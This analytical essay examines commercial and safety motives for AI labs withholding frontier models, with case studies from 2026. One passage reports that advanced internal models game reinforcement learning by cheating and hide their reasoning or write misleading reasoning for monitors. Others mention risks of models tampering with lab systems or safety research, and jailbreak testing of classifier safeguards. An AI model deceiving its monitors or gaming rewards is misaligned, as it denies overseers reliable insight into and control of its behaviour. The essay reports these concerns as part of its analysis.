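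Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, with only about 10% going to the final training runs that produced released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research. A follower that already knows which ideas work could skip many of those experiments and spend a larger share of its budget on final runs.

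MiniMax fits this prediction, with a share of 22.6%. But Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), the maker of GLM-5.3, spent 12.3%, not much more than OpenAI. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on its video models. Without them it would be about 12%, though that understates the share because some of the research budget went on video. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive because it covers three companies and has wide error margins.

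Even a clear pattern wouldn't show that the API was responsible. Ideas also spread through publications and rumors, and sometimes a follower only needs to know that something is possible. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that OpenAI and Google, which have plenty of computing power, developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. Labs with less computing power could then replicate them, and they needed the idea more than the original models' outputs.

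A follower cut off from the best closed model can also use another teacher. Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today* that the best open-weight models are now strong enough to replace Claude or GPT in that role. They may even be easier to learn from, since anyone can modify them. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that Chinese labs would suffer only a temporary setback if American labs delayed or restricted their future models. Independent labs would be hurt most, because the large technology companies have plenty of their own data.

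Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview, so few rivals can have trained on its outputs. Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 still caught up with it in hacking ability within the time followers usually take. This suggests that restricting access to a model slows followers only modestly, but it is a single case, and Zhipu AI could have learned from other closed models in the meantime.

### What a chip earns

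The computing-power argument for holding back doesn't depend on what rivals do. A chip serving customers can't train a model or run an experiment at the same time. The opportunity cost of serving customers is whatever the chip would have earned in its best other use.

Anthropic's accounts make a rough estimate possible. In October 2026 it filed an S-1, the document a US company submits before selling shares to the public. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Most went on research and development, and an estimated share of less than a third went on serving customers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives revenue for the same six months as $16.286 billion. Each dollar of computing for customers therefore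 brought in at least

$$\frac{16.286}{8.945/3}\approx 5.5$$

dollars of revenue.

Suppose the lab pays $2 an hour for one chip, within the $1.50 to $3.00 range that Denain and Wu used in their estimates. If the chip serves customers, that hour earns about $11. If the lab can't get more chips, using the hour for research means giving up that $11 in revenue, although the lab pays only $2 for the chip.

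One researcher in an interview study suggested that $100,000 of computing might do AI research that would cost $1 million in salaries. At that ratio, an hour of computing used for research is worth $20, and the lab should do research with it instead of serving customers. But the ratio was only an illustration, and if research returns less than 5.5 times its cost, the lab should serve customers instead.

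The $11 is also an average, and an additional hour of computing would earn less. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing through May 2029, according to a SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026). At the average rate, that much computing would bring in about $6.8 billion a month from customers. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's entire revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, or $5.6 billion a month. To more than double its sales, Anthropic would almost certainly have to cut its prices. Customers also pay today's prices only because earlier research kept Claude among the leading models, so part of the $11 is a return on that research.

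This argument depends on chips being scarce, because otherwise the lab could rent enough for both uses. Chips were scarce in 2026. Axios reported in April that the largest cloud companies would invest nearly $700 billion that year and still not buy enough computing power to meet demand (*AI's compute wars*, 2026). *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. The Information reported that Claude had become less reliable because Anthropic's servers couldn't keep up with customer demand.

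The labs are buying more computing power as fast as they can. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the growth in spending at about threefold a year for OpenAI and fourfold for Anthropic. If the shortage eases, this reason for holding back models will weaken.

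SpaceX doesn't fit the argument well, because it develops its own model, Grok, yet rents computing power to Anthropic and Google. It evidently expects some of its chips to earn more as rentals to competitors than in research on Grok. Perhaps only the leading labs can earn more by using chips for research than by renting them out.

Scarce computing power is a stronger reason to hold back large models than small ones. With a fixed number of chips, a model that needs five times as much computing per answer must sell for five times the price per answer to earn as much per hour. A draft blog post that Anthropic published by accident described Mythos as compute-intensive and very expensive. A lab with such a model might do best to use it internally and sell a smaller one.

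But even forecasters who expect research to absorb most of the chips think sales will continue. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that the leading company will put 35% of its computing into research experiments, 20% into generating training data and 5–10% into running AI researchers. Serving customers would still take around 20%, more than 20 times the computing it took in 2024.

### When the model does the lab's research

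Stix and colleagues argued that the leading lab could pull further ahead by using its best model for its own research. Secrecy adds to the advantage, because rivals can't respond to progress they don't know about.

Holding back a model widens a lab's lead if the model speeds up the lab's research more than its rivals'. Suppose a lab is three months ahead and its new model makes research go 1.5 times as fast. If the lab keeps the model and its rivals get no speedup, after six months it has done nine months' worth of research at the old pace while they have done six. Its lead has doubled to six months' worth of research. If it sells the model and rivals use it equally well, the lead stays at three months' worth, which rivals can now cover in two months.

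However, rivals have their own models. If those make research go 1.4 times as fast, withholding the better model adds only 0.6 months of research to the lead over those six months. The benefit depends on how much better the lab's model is at research than the next best one, just as it depended on the gap in cost in the contract-review example. It is large only if the leader's model can do research that a model three months older can't do at all.

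Anthropic's figures suggest that AI ability can rise quickly. Infobae's article *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026) cites the company's S-1 filing, which reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. Stix and colleagues note that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months.

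Code is only part of research, and lines of code are a weak measure of progress. Anthropic tried to measure the research itself in a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development. It estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic based this on ratings by its own models, so the exact figure is somewhat doubtful. Still, given such a large increase in six months, a model a few months behind may be a much weaker researcher.

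Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's S-1, a filing for investors, as making "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI, the core of the company's plan. He also reads it as warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Companies have legal reasons to list every risk in such a filing, but this is still evidence of a commercial motive, separate from safety, for using models internally.

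### What AI researchers expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger asked researchers whether labs would release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. They invited 182 people and interviewed 25 of them for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier labs, four used to, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

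Twenty of the 25 gave a clear answer. Ten expected labs to keep such models internal, and four expected a public release. The other six thought it would depend on the company or on government, or that labs would sell weaker versions and keep the full ones. The paper's abstract says 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve such models for internal use. That figure is probably higher because the claim is looser.

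The most common argument for keeping models internal, raised in 12 interviews, was that selling them would help competitors. Ten people mentioned limited computing power. Six mentioned security or the spread of capabilities, including through distillation. This last category mixes safety and commercial reasons, since a researcher may fear that others will misuse a model or that they will copy it.

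On the other side, ten people pointed to the need for revenue and investment. A startup founder said researchers overestimate the chance of secrecy because they think mostly about superintelligence, while the labs have to raise another $20 billion every year. Seven expected government to step in, and one predicted that the FBI would raid a lab that kept such a model to itself. Six thought a company's culture or business model would decide whether it held back. Four argued that outsiders would find more valuable uses than the lab could, since labs know little about other fields. Three doubted labs could keep their secrets, because employees change jobs and other people make the same discoveries.

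The study is more useful for the arguments it collects than for measuring how common each view is. Ten of the 25 interviewees were found through personal networks and referrals. A single author developed the categories of argument, and Field and colleagues used Claude to sort the interviewees' positions. The interviews took place before the restricted releases of 2026, which may have changed some interviewees' views in either direction.

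### The pressure to release

A lab that stops selling still has to pay for its chips. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company's customers have made no matching commitment and can leave at any time.

Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand. With no revenue, and leaving out salaries and other costs, that would pay for a little over three years of computing at its third-quarter rate of about $40 billion a year, or about 15 months if spending kept growing fourfold a year. Anthropic could therefore afford to keep a single model off the market for a few months, but pulling back from sales more generally would require either investors who agreed to it or much slower growth.

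Google, by contrast, has large profits from other businesses. For this reason, some of the researchers in Field and colleagues' study expected labs inside big technology companies to have more freedom to keep models internal.

A lab that delays can also lose customers to competitors. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which Mowshowitz considers disappointing by the company's standards. He attributes the slowdown mainly to customers preferring other labs' models, though some people blame the season. OpenAI seems to have faced the same pressure in 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* argues that OpenAI could have trained GPT-5 with more computing power, but this would have taken longer and the market was unlikely to wait.

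Selling a model brings in information as well as money. Millions of users try things that a lab's staff wouldn't think of, and their complaints show the lab where the model fails. This feedback matters much more in law or medicine, where the lab has few experts to judge the answers, than it does for a model that writes research code, since the lab's own engineers are expert users of it.

Recruitment probably also favours release, though the evidence is thin. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs*. Revenue helps pay those salaries. Researchers also like to show what they have built, and people in the interview study mentioned a culture of boasting about capabilities. But a lab with a much better internal model can offer researchers the chance to work with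 it, a strong attraction if nobody outside can.

One researcher in the study described a compromise where a lab trains a large model, never releases it, and distills it into cheaper ones for customers. Rivals then have only these weaker models to copy and to use in their own research, and each answer takes less computing power. But the model on sale still has to be better than what customers can get elsewhere. A lab three months ahead of its competitors can sell a model two months behind its best and keep its customers, but if the model is four months behind, they can get a better one from a competitor.

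## What labs have held back, and the reasons they gave

Labs have withheld capabilities by keeping models private, limiting them to a few customers, or delaying their sale. They have also sold public versions that won't answer some questions, and stopped publishing research that competitors could use.

| Form of withholding | Example | Date | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Anthropic's Model 2 | August 2026 | Routine exploratory model |
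| Chosen partners only | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Hacking ability |
| Safeguarded version for the public | Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Misuse in hacking, biology and chemistry; copying |
| Delay | Google's Gemini 4 Argon | September 2026 | Safety, with cyber defenders going first |
| Unpublished methods | Google DeepMind's research papers | April 2025 | Competition, according to staff |

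AI labs held back models before they began selling access to them. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which wrote unusually fluent text for its time, but published only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model for fake news and spam. It published larger versions over the following months and the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Unlike today's leading labs, OpenAI was a nonprofit with nothing to sell when it announced GPT-2, so it had little commercial reason to hold the model back, although critics accused it of seeking publicity.

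### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, according to *Claude Mythos Preview*, an unofficial summary of the model's system card (a lab's description of a model's abilities and safety tests). Anthropic announced the model publicly on April 7. It said the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that it would not put the model on general sale.

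*Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven partners that would get the model instead: Google, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services; the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom; the network equipment maker Cisco; the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They were to search their own systems and open-source software for weaknesses, and share what they learned as far as they could. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the free usage ended, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

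Anthropic gave examples of the hazard. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to the machine. The model also combined several flaws in Linux to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* reported that Anthropic's best public model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, had found about 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source software, while Mythos Preview could find tens of thousands. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, expected other companies to release comparable models in six to 18 months.

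Some outside researchers doubted that the restriction kept much from attackers. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos*, reported that the security firm AISLE had used small, freely downloadable models to detect several of the bugs in Anthropic's announcement. But AISLE had shown those models the pieces of code that contained the bugs. Spencer Whitman of Gray Swan, another security firm, told Nolan that the hard part was finding a weak point among millions of lines of code and verifying that an attacker could use it. Mythos Preview had reportedly done both by itself. The restriction therefore probably did more to stop unskilled attackers than expert teams, who could have built something similar from smaller models. Some open-source developers objected that every defender should have the model, not just the ones Anthropic picked.

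Anthropic said it had no plans to sell Mythos Preview itself to the public, but it wanted all its customers to use models of that class eventually, once it had safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It said it would try these safeguards on a weaker Opus model first.

On June 2, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 organizations from more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people.

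### One model under two names

A week later, on June 9, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model: Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for its Glasswing partners. When a Fable customer asks about hacking, biology or chemistry, or appears to be collecting answers for distillation, a separate AI system called a classifier sends the request to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic tells the customer when this happens, and said it happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5 came without the hacking safeguards. Both versions cost $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million of output, 40% of the price of Mythos Preview.

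Anthropic made three statements about its safeguards within two weeks that are somewhat hard to reconcile. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026) reports that on May 28 Anthropic said it had made "swift progress" on safeguards and would release models of this class to all customers within weeks. On June 2 it wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built safeguards robust enough for such a release, and on June 9 it said it had built them.

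Part of the explanation may be that Anthropic gave up precision to release sooner. On June 2 it had said the challenge was to make safeguards both strong and precise. The safeguards it launched a week later blocked much harmless work, including most biology and chemistry questions, which Anthropic said it had accepted to release Fable quickly. They do seem to have been strong. A public bounty program produced no universal jailbreak (a method that gets past the safeguards on any request) in more than 1,000 hours of testing, although AISI made progress towards one in a short trial.

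Besides the concern about misuse, Anthropic rationed Fable because it was short of computing power. Customers who paid by the token could use it fully from the first day. Subscribers, who pay a flat fee, had it at no extra cost only until June 22. After that, they would have to buy usage credits until Anthropic had enough computing power to include it again. One would expect a lab short of chips to limit flat-fee customers.

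The US government later used its export control powers to order a halt to all use of the two models, Anthropic announced. The company took both offline and eventually restored them.

On October 6 Anthropic moved its Glasswing partners into a larger program that any qualifying security professional can apply to join. The program has three levels of access and covers Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 as well as Mythos 5.1. By then, Anthropic was mostly restricting what a model would do for a given customer, whereas in April it had restricted who could use the model at all.

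### Model 2

Anthropic disclosed a stronger model, "Model 2", in an August 14, 2026 report on the risks of its models, and said it had no plans to release it. Staff used Model 2 heavily for coding, generating data and other work that a model does by itself. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions that it routinely trains and tests but doesn't intend to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*), and it did not say that the model was too dangerous to sell.

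How much customers were missing depends on the test. *Chinese Models Close In* (Lü, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, gave scores on CoBench, a set of 449 real research and development problems from inside Anthropic. Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic estimated that a model able to replace its technical staff would need to score at least 85%. On Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's general index, Model 2 was only about 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, with a wide margin of error.

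Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, estimated that those 1.5 points equal about a month of progress. He guessed that they understated the model's ability, because Anthropic may not have given it the general skills that a product needs. He thought Anthropic might have good reasons for keeping it internal, such as having specialized it for its own tasks, thinking it too dangerous, or worrying that it would speed up other labs.

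Selling the model might also have brought in little money. Lü cited data from the payments company Ramp showing that Fable 5 accounted for only 11.4% of what businesses spent on Anthropic's models. If most customers pass over the best model already on sale, one that is slightly better in general use won't bring in much more. But a 12-point gain on Anthropic's own research problems is immediately useful to the company. Anthropic judged, though, that AI had noticeably sped up its research but had not yet doubled its pace.

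Lü thought Anthropic had a commercial motive for the disclosure. The company was preparing to sell shares, and by revealing a stronger model it could tell investors that it was still ahead while Chinese competitors were catching up. That motive would better explain why Anthropic disclosed Model 2 than why it held the model back.

### Gemini 4 Argon and other delays

On September 30, 2026, Google said it would withhold its best model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for now, as AFP reported in *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). It first gave the model to a small group of testers working on cyber defense. Schenck (2026) reported in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* that Google would widen access once it was satisfied that the model was robust enough. Paying API customers and Google AI Ultra subscribers would be next, but there was no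 date for a general launch, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*.

The wait lasted 13 days. On October 13, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers, and the model has been on general sale since. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026) gives the introductory price as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, doubling after November 30. Google also extended its Fairwind Program, which gives vetted partners access to its models for cyber defense, to hundreds more organizations.

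Google's thirteen-day delay did little to protect its lead and gave defenders little time. Glasswing partners, by comparison, had two months before the public got a model of the same class. Giving customers on an expensive plan access first is also a little suspicious, since paying more doesn't make someone a safer user. Google may have wanted to ration computing power or start with customers it could easily identify.

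Google probably had less to gain from holding back Argon than Anthropic had from holding back Model 2. Google's software engineers submitted over 35% more code written by AI agents when they used Argon, but the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end speedup of AI research.

In August 2026, OpenAI was slowing the release of Astra for a similar reason. The company could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities, Axios reported. By late October, GPT-6 Astra was available to the public.

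### Research that labs stop publishing

A lab can also sell its models freely but withhold research on how it made them. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, mostly from interviews with current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Papers on generative AI that the company considered strategic faced a six-month embargo, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper should be published. One researcher could not imagine the company today publishing the papers on the transformer, the design behind nearly all modern language models, which Google researchers described publicly in 2017. DeepMind replied that it was still committed to publishing and contributing to the wider research community.

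Safety played little part in this account. The embargo applied to work of strategic value, and the staff who described it talked mainly about competitors. If followers need the leading labs' ideas more than their models' outputs, as Epoch AI's history of the field suggests, withholding papers may slow them more than restricting models does. An embargo also doesn't reduce a lab's sales. It mainly hurts researchers who want credit for their work and the many outsiders who would have built on it.

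### What labs gain from restricted access

Nine days after the Mythos announcement, The Economist argued that labs benefit from releasing models in stages, whatever their intentions (*Why Anthropic and OpenAI are locking up their latest models*, 2026). By then, OpenAI had announced that it would offer a version of GPT-5.4 with strong hacking abilities only to vetted users.

Two of the gains from holding a model back were protection against copying and less demand on overloaded computers. Mythos Preview cost five times as much as Opus 4.6, which The Economist took as a sign that it needed far more computing power. But two months later Anthropic sold Mythos 5, a model of at least similar ability, for 40% of Mythos Preview's price, so the earlier price could also have reflected how few customers had access.

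The third gain was power over the companies that build products on the labs' models. Cursor, an AI coding tool, is popular partly because customers can switch the model inside it. Cursor can't offer a model it can't access, so a customer who wants the best one may go to the lab's own tool, such as Claude Code or Codex. The lab gains this advantage only if it puts the restricted model in its own product. Between April and June 2026 ordinary Claude Code customers didn't have Mythos Preview either, and in June Anthropic offered Fable 5 to every developer through the API. So this is more something a lab could do than something Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. But Anthropic's engineers could still use the model to improve Claude Code, while most of Cursor's other suppliers and competitors had nothing like it.

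Restricting the model also brought Anthropic free publicity. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named partners, and the board of an Asian bank soon called in its chief executive to ask how the bank could join. We can't tell from this whether Anthropic would have restricted the model without the publicity.

### The debate about never releasing

In July 2026, Sam Altman disavowed hoarding OpenAI's best models, telling Big Technology that "concentration of power with AI is a terrifying thing." OpenAI delayed Astra the next month but later released it, which was consistent with his statement. His statement left open how long OpenAI might delay a model and what it would do with one it couldn't make safe.

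*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on November 24, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with discussions at the two labs. They said that both labs had unreleased models, including those behind that autumn's mathematical proofs, that were far more powerful than anything on sale, and that the labs were struggling to make them safe enough to release. Many employees no longer believed this was possible. People in and around the labs were debating whether the labs should stop releasing their strongest models and use them only internally, and some wanted to stop training new ones altogether.

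The employees worried about controlling the models as well as about customers misusing them. As models become more capable, they get better at earning high scores in reinforcement learning by cheating. The labs have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch this cheating. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning, or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

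One proposal was to keep the strongest models inside the labs and let outsiders benefit through products built on them, in business, science, mathematics and other fields. Big Technology had suggested much the same in July as a way to make money. A lab that sells finished products has more control over what customers can do, gives competitors less to copy, and becomes the only company that can build those products.

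But this proposal deals with dangerous customers much better than with dangerous models. The lab's own staff would still be running the model, probably on more tasks than before. Mills reported that unreleased models were responsible for some of the industry's worst safety incidents, including the hacking of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Anthropic also said that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed the initial training of a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases.

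Employees told Mills they feared that executives would put profit before safety, mainly by releasing unsafe models. Commercial pressure can therefore lead a lab to sell a model it should hold back, as well as to withhold one that is safe to sell.

### Telling the motives apart

A lab's conduct helps to separate safety motives from commercial ones only where the two would lead it to do different things.

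Safety and commercial motives should lead a lab to restrict different things. A lab worried about hacking has reason to block hacking and sell everything else, while a lab guarding its lead would rather keep whatever its rivals would find most useful. The two motives should also lead to different decisions about who gets access. Making AI models doesn't make a large software company with good security a more dangerous user, so a program that admits such companies but excludes the lab's rivals looks commercially motivated.

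A lab that withholds a model for safety reasons can normally say what would have to change before it released the model, and outsiders can then check whether it kept its word. A lab can easily make a promise without conditions or a date, because outsiders would struggle to show that the promise had been broken.

Whether a lab limits its own use of a withheld model is a less clear sign of its sincerity. A lab that fears criminals will misuse the model can use it heavily in-house and still be sincere. But if the lab fears that the model will deceive people or escape their control, the danger exists inside the lab too, and heavy internal use would be hard to reconcile with the stated reason.

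Mythos Preview does fairly well on these tests. In April Anthropic withheld the whole model, including for ordinary programming and office work, although the hazard it cited was hacking. It then had no safeguard that could separate hacking from ordinary work. In June it began selling most of the model's abilities but kept restricting the dangerous ones, which is what a lab concerned about hacking should do.

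Biology fits less well. Fable 5, the public model, passed most biology and chemistry questions to an older model, so most drug companies couldn't use it for drug design. Anthropic's own protein designers, meanwhile, used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of that work about tenfold, and were following up promising candidates for nine of the 14 proteins they had targeted. The safeguard addressed a real danger, because the same skills that help to design gene therapies could help to design a virus. But Anthropic admitted that it was too broad, and said it would give some biomedical researchers fuller access within weeks.

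Anthropic didn't shut out all its rivals. Google, Amazon and Microsoft got Mythos Preview at launch, although Google was developing Argon and the other two also make their own models. Their access is weaker evidence of Anthropic's willingness to share with rivals than it seems, because all three are also business partners that sell Claude through their cloud services. OpenAI wasn't among the eleven named partners, but Anthropic didn't name the other 40 or so organizations that got access.

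Anthropic published a path to release and followed it within about nine weeks, which counts in its favor. Graham had expected a lead of at least six months, and a lab trying to make the most of being the only one with such a model would have waited longer. The need for revenue could also explain the quick release, so the timing is better evidence that Anthropic wasn't hoarding the model than that it was being cautious.

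Anthropic said in its risk report on Mythos Preview that its staff used the model heavily for coding and generating data. Using the model internally while restricting outside access is consistent with a fear of criminal hackers. But the report also covers the danger that a model could tamper with the company's own systems or safety research, and restricting outside access does nothing to reduce that danger. Overall, safety explains the restriction better than profit does, with biology as the clearest exception.

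Anthropic did not name a hazard that restricting Model 2 would address. It withheld the model from everyone outside the company, friendly or not, and published no conditions for release. It used the model heavily itself, with some precautions. *Risk Report* (2026) describes a review before internal deployment and monitoring of how staff use models. None of this suggests that Anthropic kept Model 2 private for safety, and the company never gave that as its reason.

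That leaves two explanations: Anthropic may have wanted a better research tool than its competitors had, or it may have thought that an experimental model slightly ahead of Mythos 5 wasn't worth the cost of launching. CoBench scores for the newer versions of Fable would help decide between them. If one of those versions scored above 62.8%, customers waited only a few months for what Model 2 could do, which makes the second explanation more likely. The first becomes more likely if Anthropic has kept selling models that score well below its internal ones.

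## How public demonstrations change the competition

Labs often show what a model can do months before they sell it, or without selling it at all. Between May and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published proofs by unreleased models that settled some of the best-known open problems in mathematics. Such a demonstration can show investors, customers and governments how far ahead a lab is, but it also shows competitors, who may use the news to catch up.

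### Proving a lead without giving it away

Kenneth Arrow pointed out in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) that buyers can't judge what a piece of information is worth until they have it, and by then they have it for free. A lab with a better way to train models has the same problem with investors, who have only the lab's word that the method works unless the lab explains it and risks a leak.

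*The Sale of Ideas* (Anton and Yao, 2002) describes a partial remedy in which the inventor gives away part of the idea and buyers judge from that part what the rest is worth. Buyers have some reason to believe the signal, because an inventor with little more to offer would be giving away nearly everything.

A lab can show what its model can do by publishing a mathematical proof the model found, while keeping the model itself. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how often prime numbers occur. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument, instead of an ordinary paper. By the next day, independent mathematicians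 had confirmed the steps with several checking programs. Outsiders could be sure that Anthropic had a very capable model, but they learned almost nothing about how to build one.

Governments also noticed Anthropic's lead in hacking. In the weeks after the company announced Mythos Preview, its chief executive met the White House chief of staff and the Treasury secretary, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. The National Security Agency was reportedly using the model, even though the US government had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Official attention can also hurt a lab, as it did when the same government later ordered the halt that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline.

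The effect on investors and recruits is harder to see. The Riemann proof came less than a month after Anthropic filed to sell shares, but a lab would want to announce such a proof whenever it found one. The Next Web reported that the Leiden Declaration, a statement by mathematicians about AI, warned of "a strong commercial incentive" to overstate what AI products can do. A computer-checked proof is hard to overstate, but a lab can more easily exaggerate what else the model is good for.

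### What competitors learn

A public demonstration mainly shows competitors that a result is achievable. Suppose an attempt on a famous problem costs $5 million in computing, and success would be worth $20 million in reputation. A lab that gives itself a 10% chance of success has an expected return of $2 million, so it shouldn't try. If it hears that another lab has succeeded with similar tools and raises its estimate to 50%, the expected return rises to $10 million and the attempt is worth making.

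On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's researchers heard rumors that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. They set an unreleased model to work on all the open ones. According to OpenAI's timeline, quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the model solved the Navier–Stokes problem about 88 hours after the first agents started. The problem asks whether the standard equations of fluid flow can break down, and OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that they can.

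The rumors overstated what Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had done. They had solved only a related problem about fluids without friction. They had worked on it for almost a year before a breakthrough on August 15, using Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Buckmaster says OpenAI eventually agreed that it had sent its first prompt after receiving information about their work. OpenAI told Scientific American and other reporters that its model had solved the frictionless problem independently and by a different method, but its solution to the full problem used a method similar to theirs. When Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on his Codex sessions, OpenAI said the model didn't look up user data, but he got no answer about training.

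We therefore can't tell how much OpenAI learned from the rumor beyond the fact that a solution was within reach. That was clearly enough to start the work, and it came at a bad time for Alpöge and Buckmaster. Competitors who hear a rumor learn that the problem can be solved, and they can still get the credit for solving it first. Once someone publishes, the second solver gets much less credit, so a lab that fears a leak has a good reason to publish quickly.

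OpenAI then told its competitors roughly what resources the proof had taken. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI says it cracked Navier-Stokes, one of math's grand challenges*, reports that up to 10,000 agents worked on it at once. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, or $5.7 million an hour, so even a $10 million proof would use less than two hours of that budget. This makes a demonstration cheap advertising, but it also means a well-funded rival can afford to repeat it.

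Anton and Yao returned to the subject in *Little Patents and Big Secrets* (2004), this time assuming that competitors can use whatever the inventor reveals. A disclosure persuades competitors that the inventor is strong, so they compete less aggressively, but it also helps them imitate the invention. Anton and Yao found that where legal protection is weak, inventors patent and disclose small inventions and keep large ones mostly secret.

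In the contract-review example, the lab's firm has a cost of 20 per contract and its rival has a cost of 40. If the rival wrongly believes that the lab's firm also has a cost of 40, it reviews 20 contracts instead of 13.3, and the lab earns 900 instead of 1,111. A demonstration that corrects this belief therefore raises the lab's profit by 211. But if the demonstration also teaches the rival how to cut its own cost, the lab gains less, and it gains nothing if the rival's cost falls to 30. The demonstration raises the lab's profit only if it closes less than half of the cost gap between the two firms.

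A finished proof probably does very little to close the gap between two labs' models, though it does spread mathematical ideas. WATTBA's *Ook OpenAI publiceert mogelijk bewijs voor VP ≠ VNP* (2026) notes that OpenAI credited an October result by Claude for one of the methods in its November proof.

Labs also disclose partial successes. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased Claude model had made progress on the Riemann hypothesis, which is that all the interesting zeros of a certain function lie on one line. *OpenAI Announces That an AI Model Cracked a Millennium Prize Problem in 88 Hours* (Yang, 2026) reports that the model had raised the share of these zeros proven to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. The announcement could have drawn rivals to the biggest prize in mathematics, but Anthropic still completed the full proof first, three months later.

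### How long rivals and customers waited

| Demonstration | Announced | A rival lab's answer | Comparable model for customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold standard (OpenAI) | July 19, 2025 | 2 days | About 4 months |
| Hacking with Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | April 7, 2026 | 7 days, with a restricted model | About 5 months |
| Unit distance problem (OpenAI) | May 20, 2026 | About a week | Probably 3 weeks |
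| Navier–Stokes (OpenAI) | September 8, 2026 | 73 days | None by late November |
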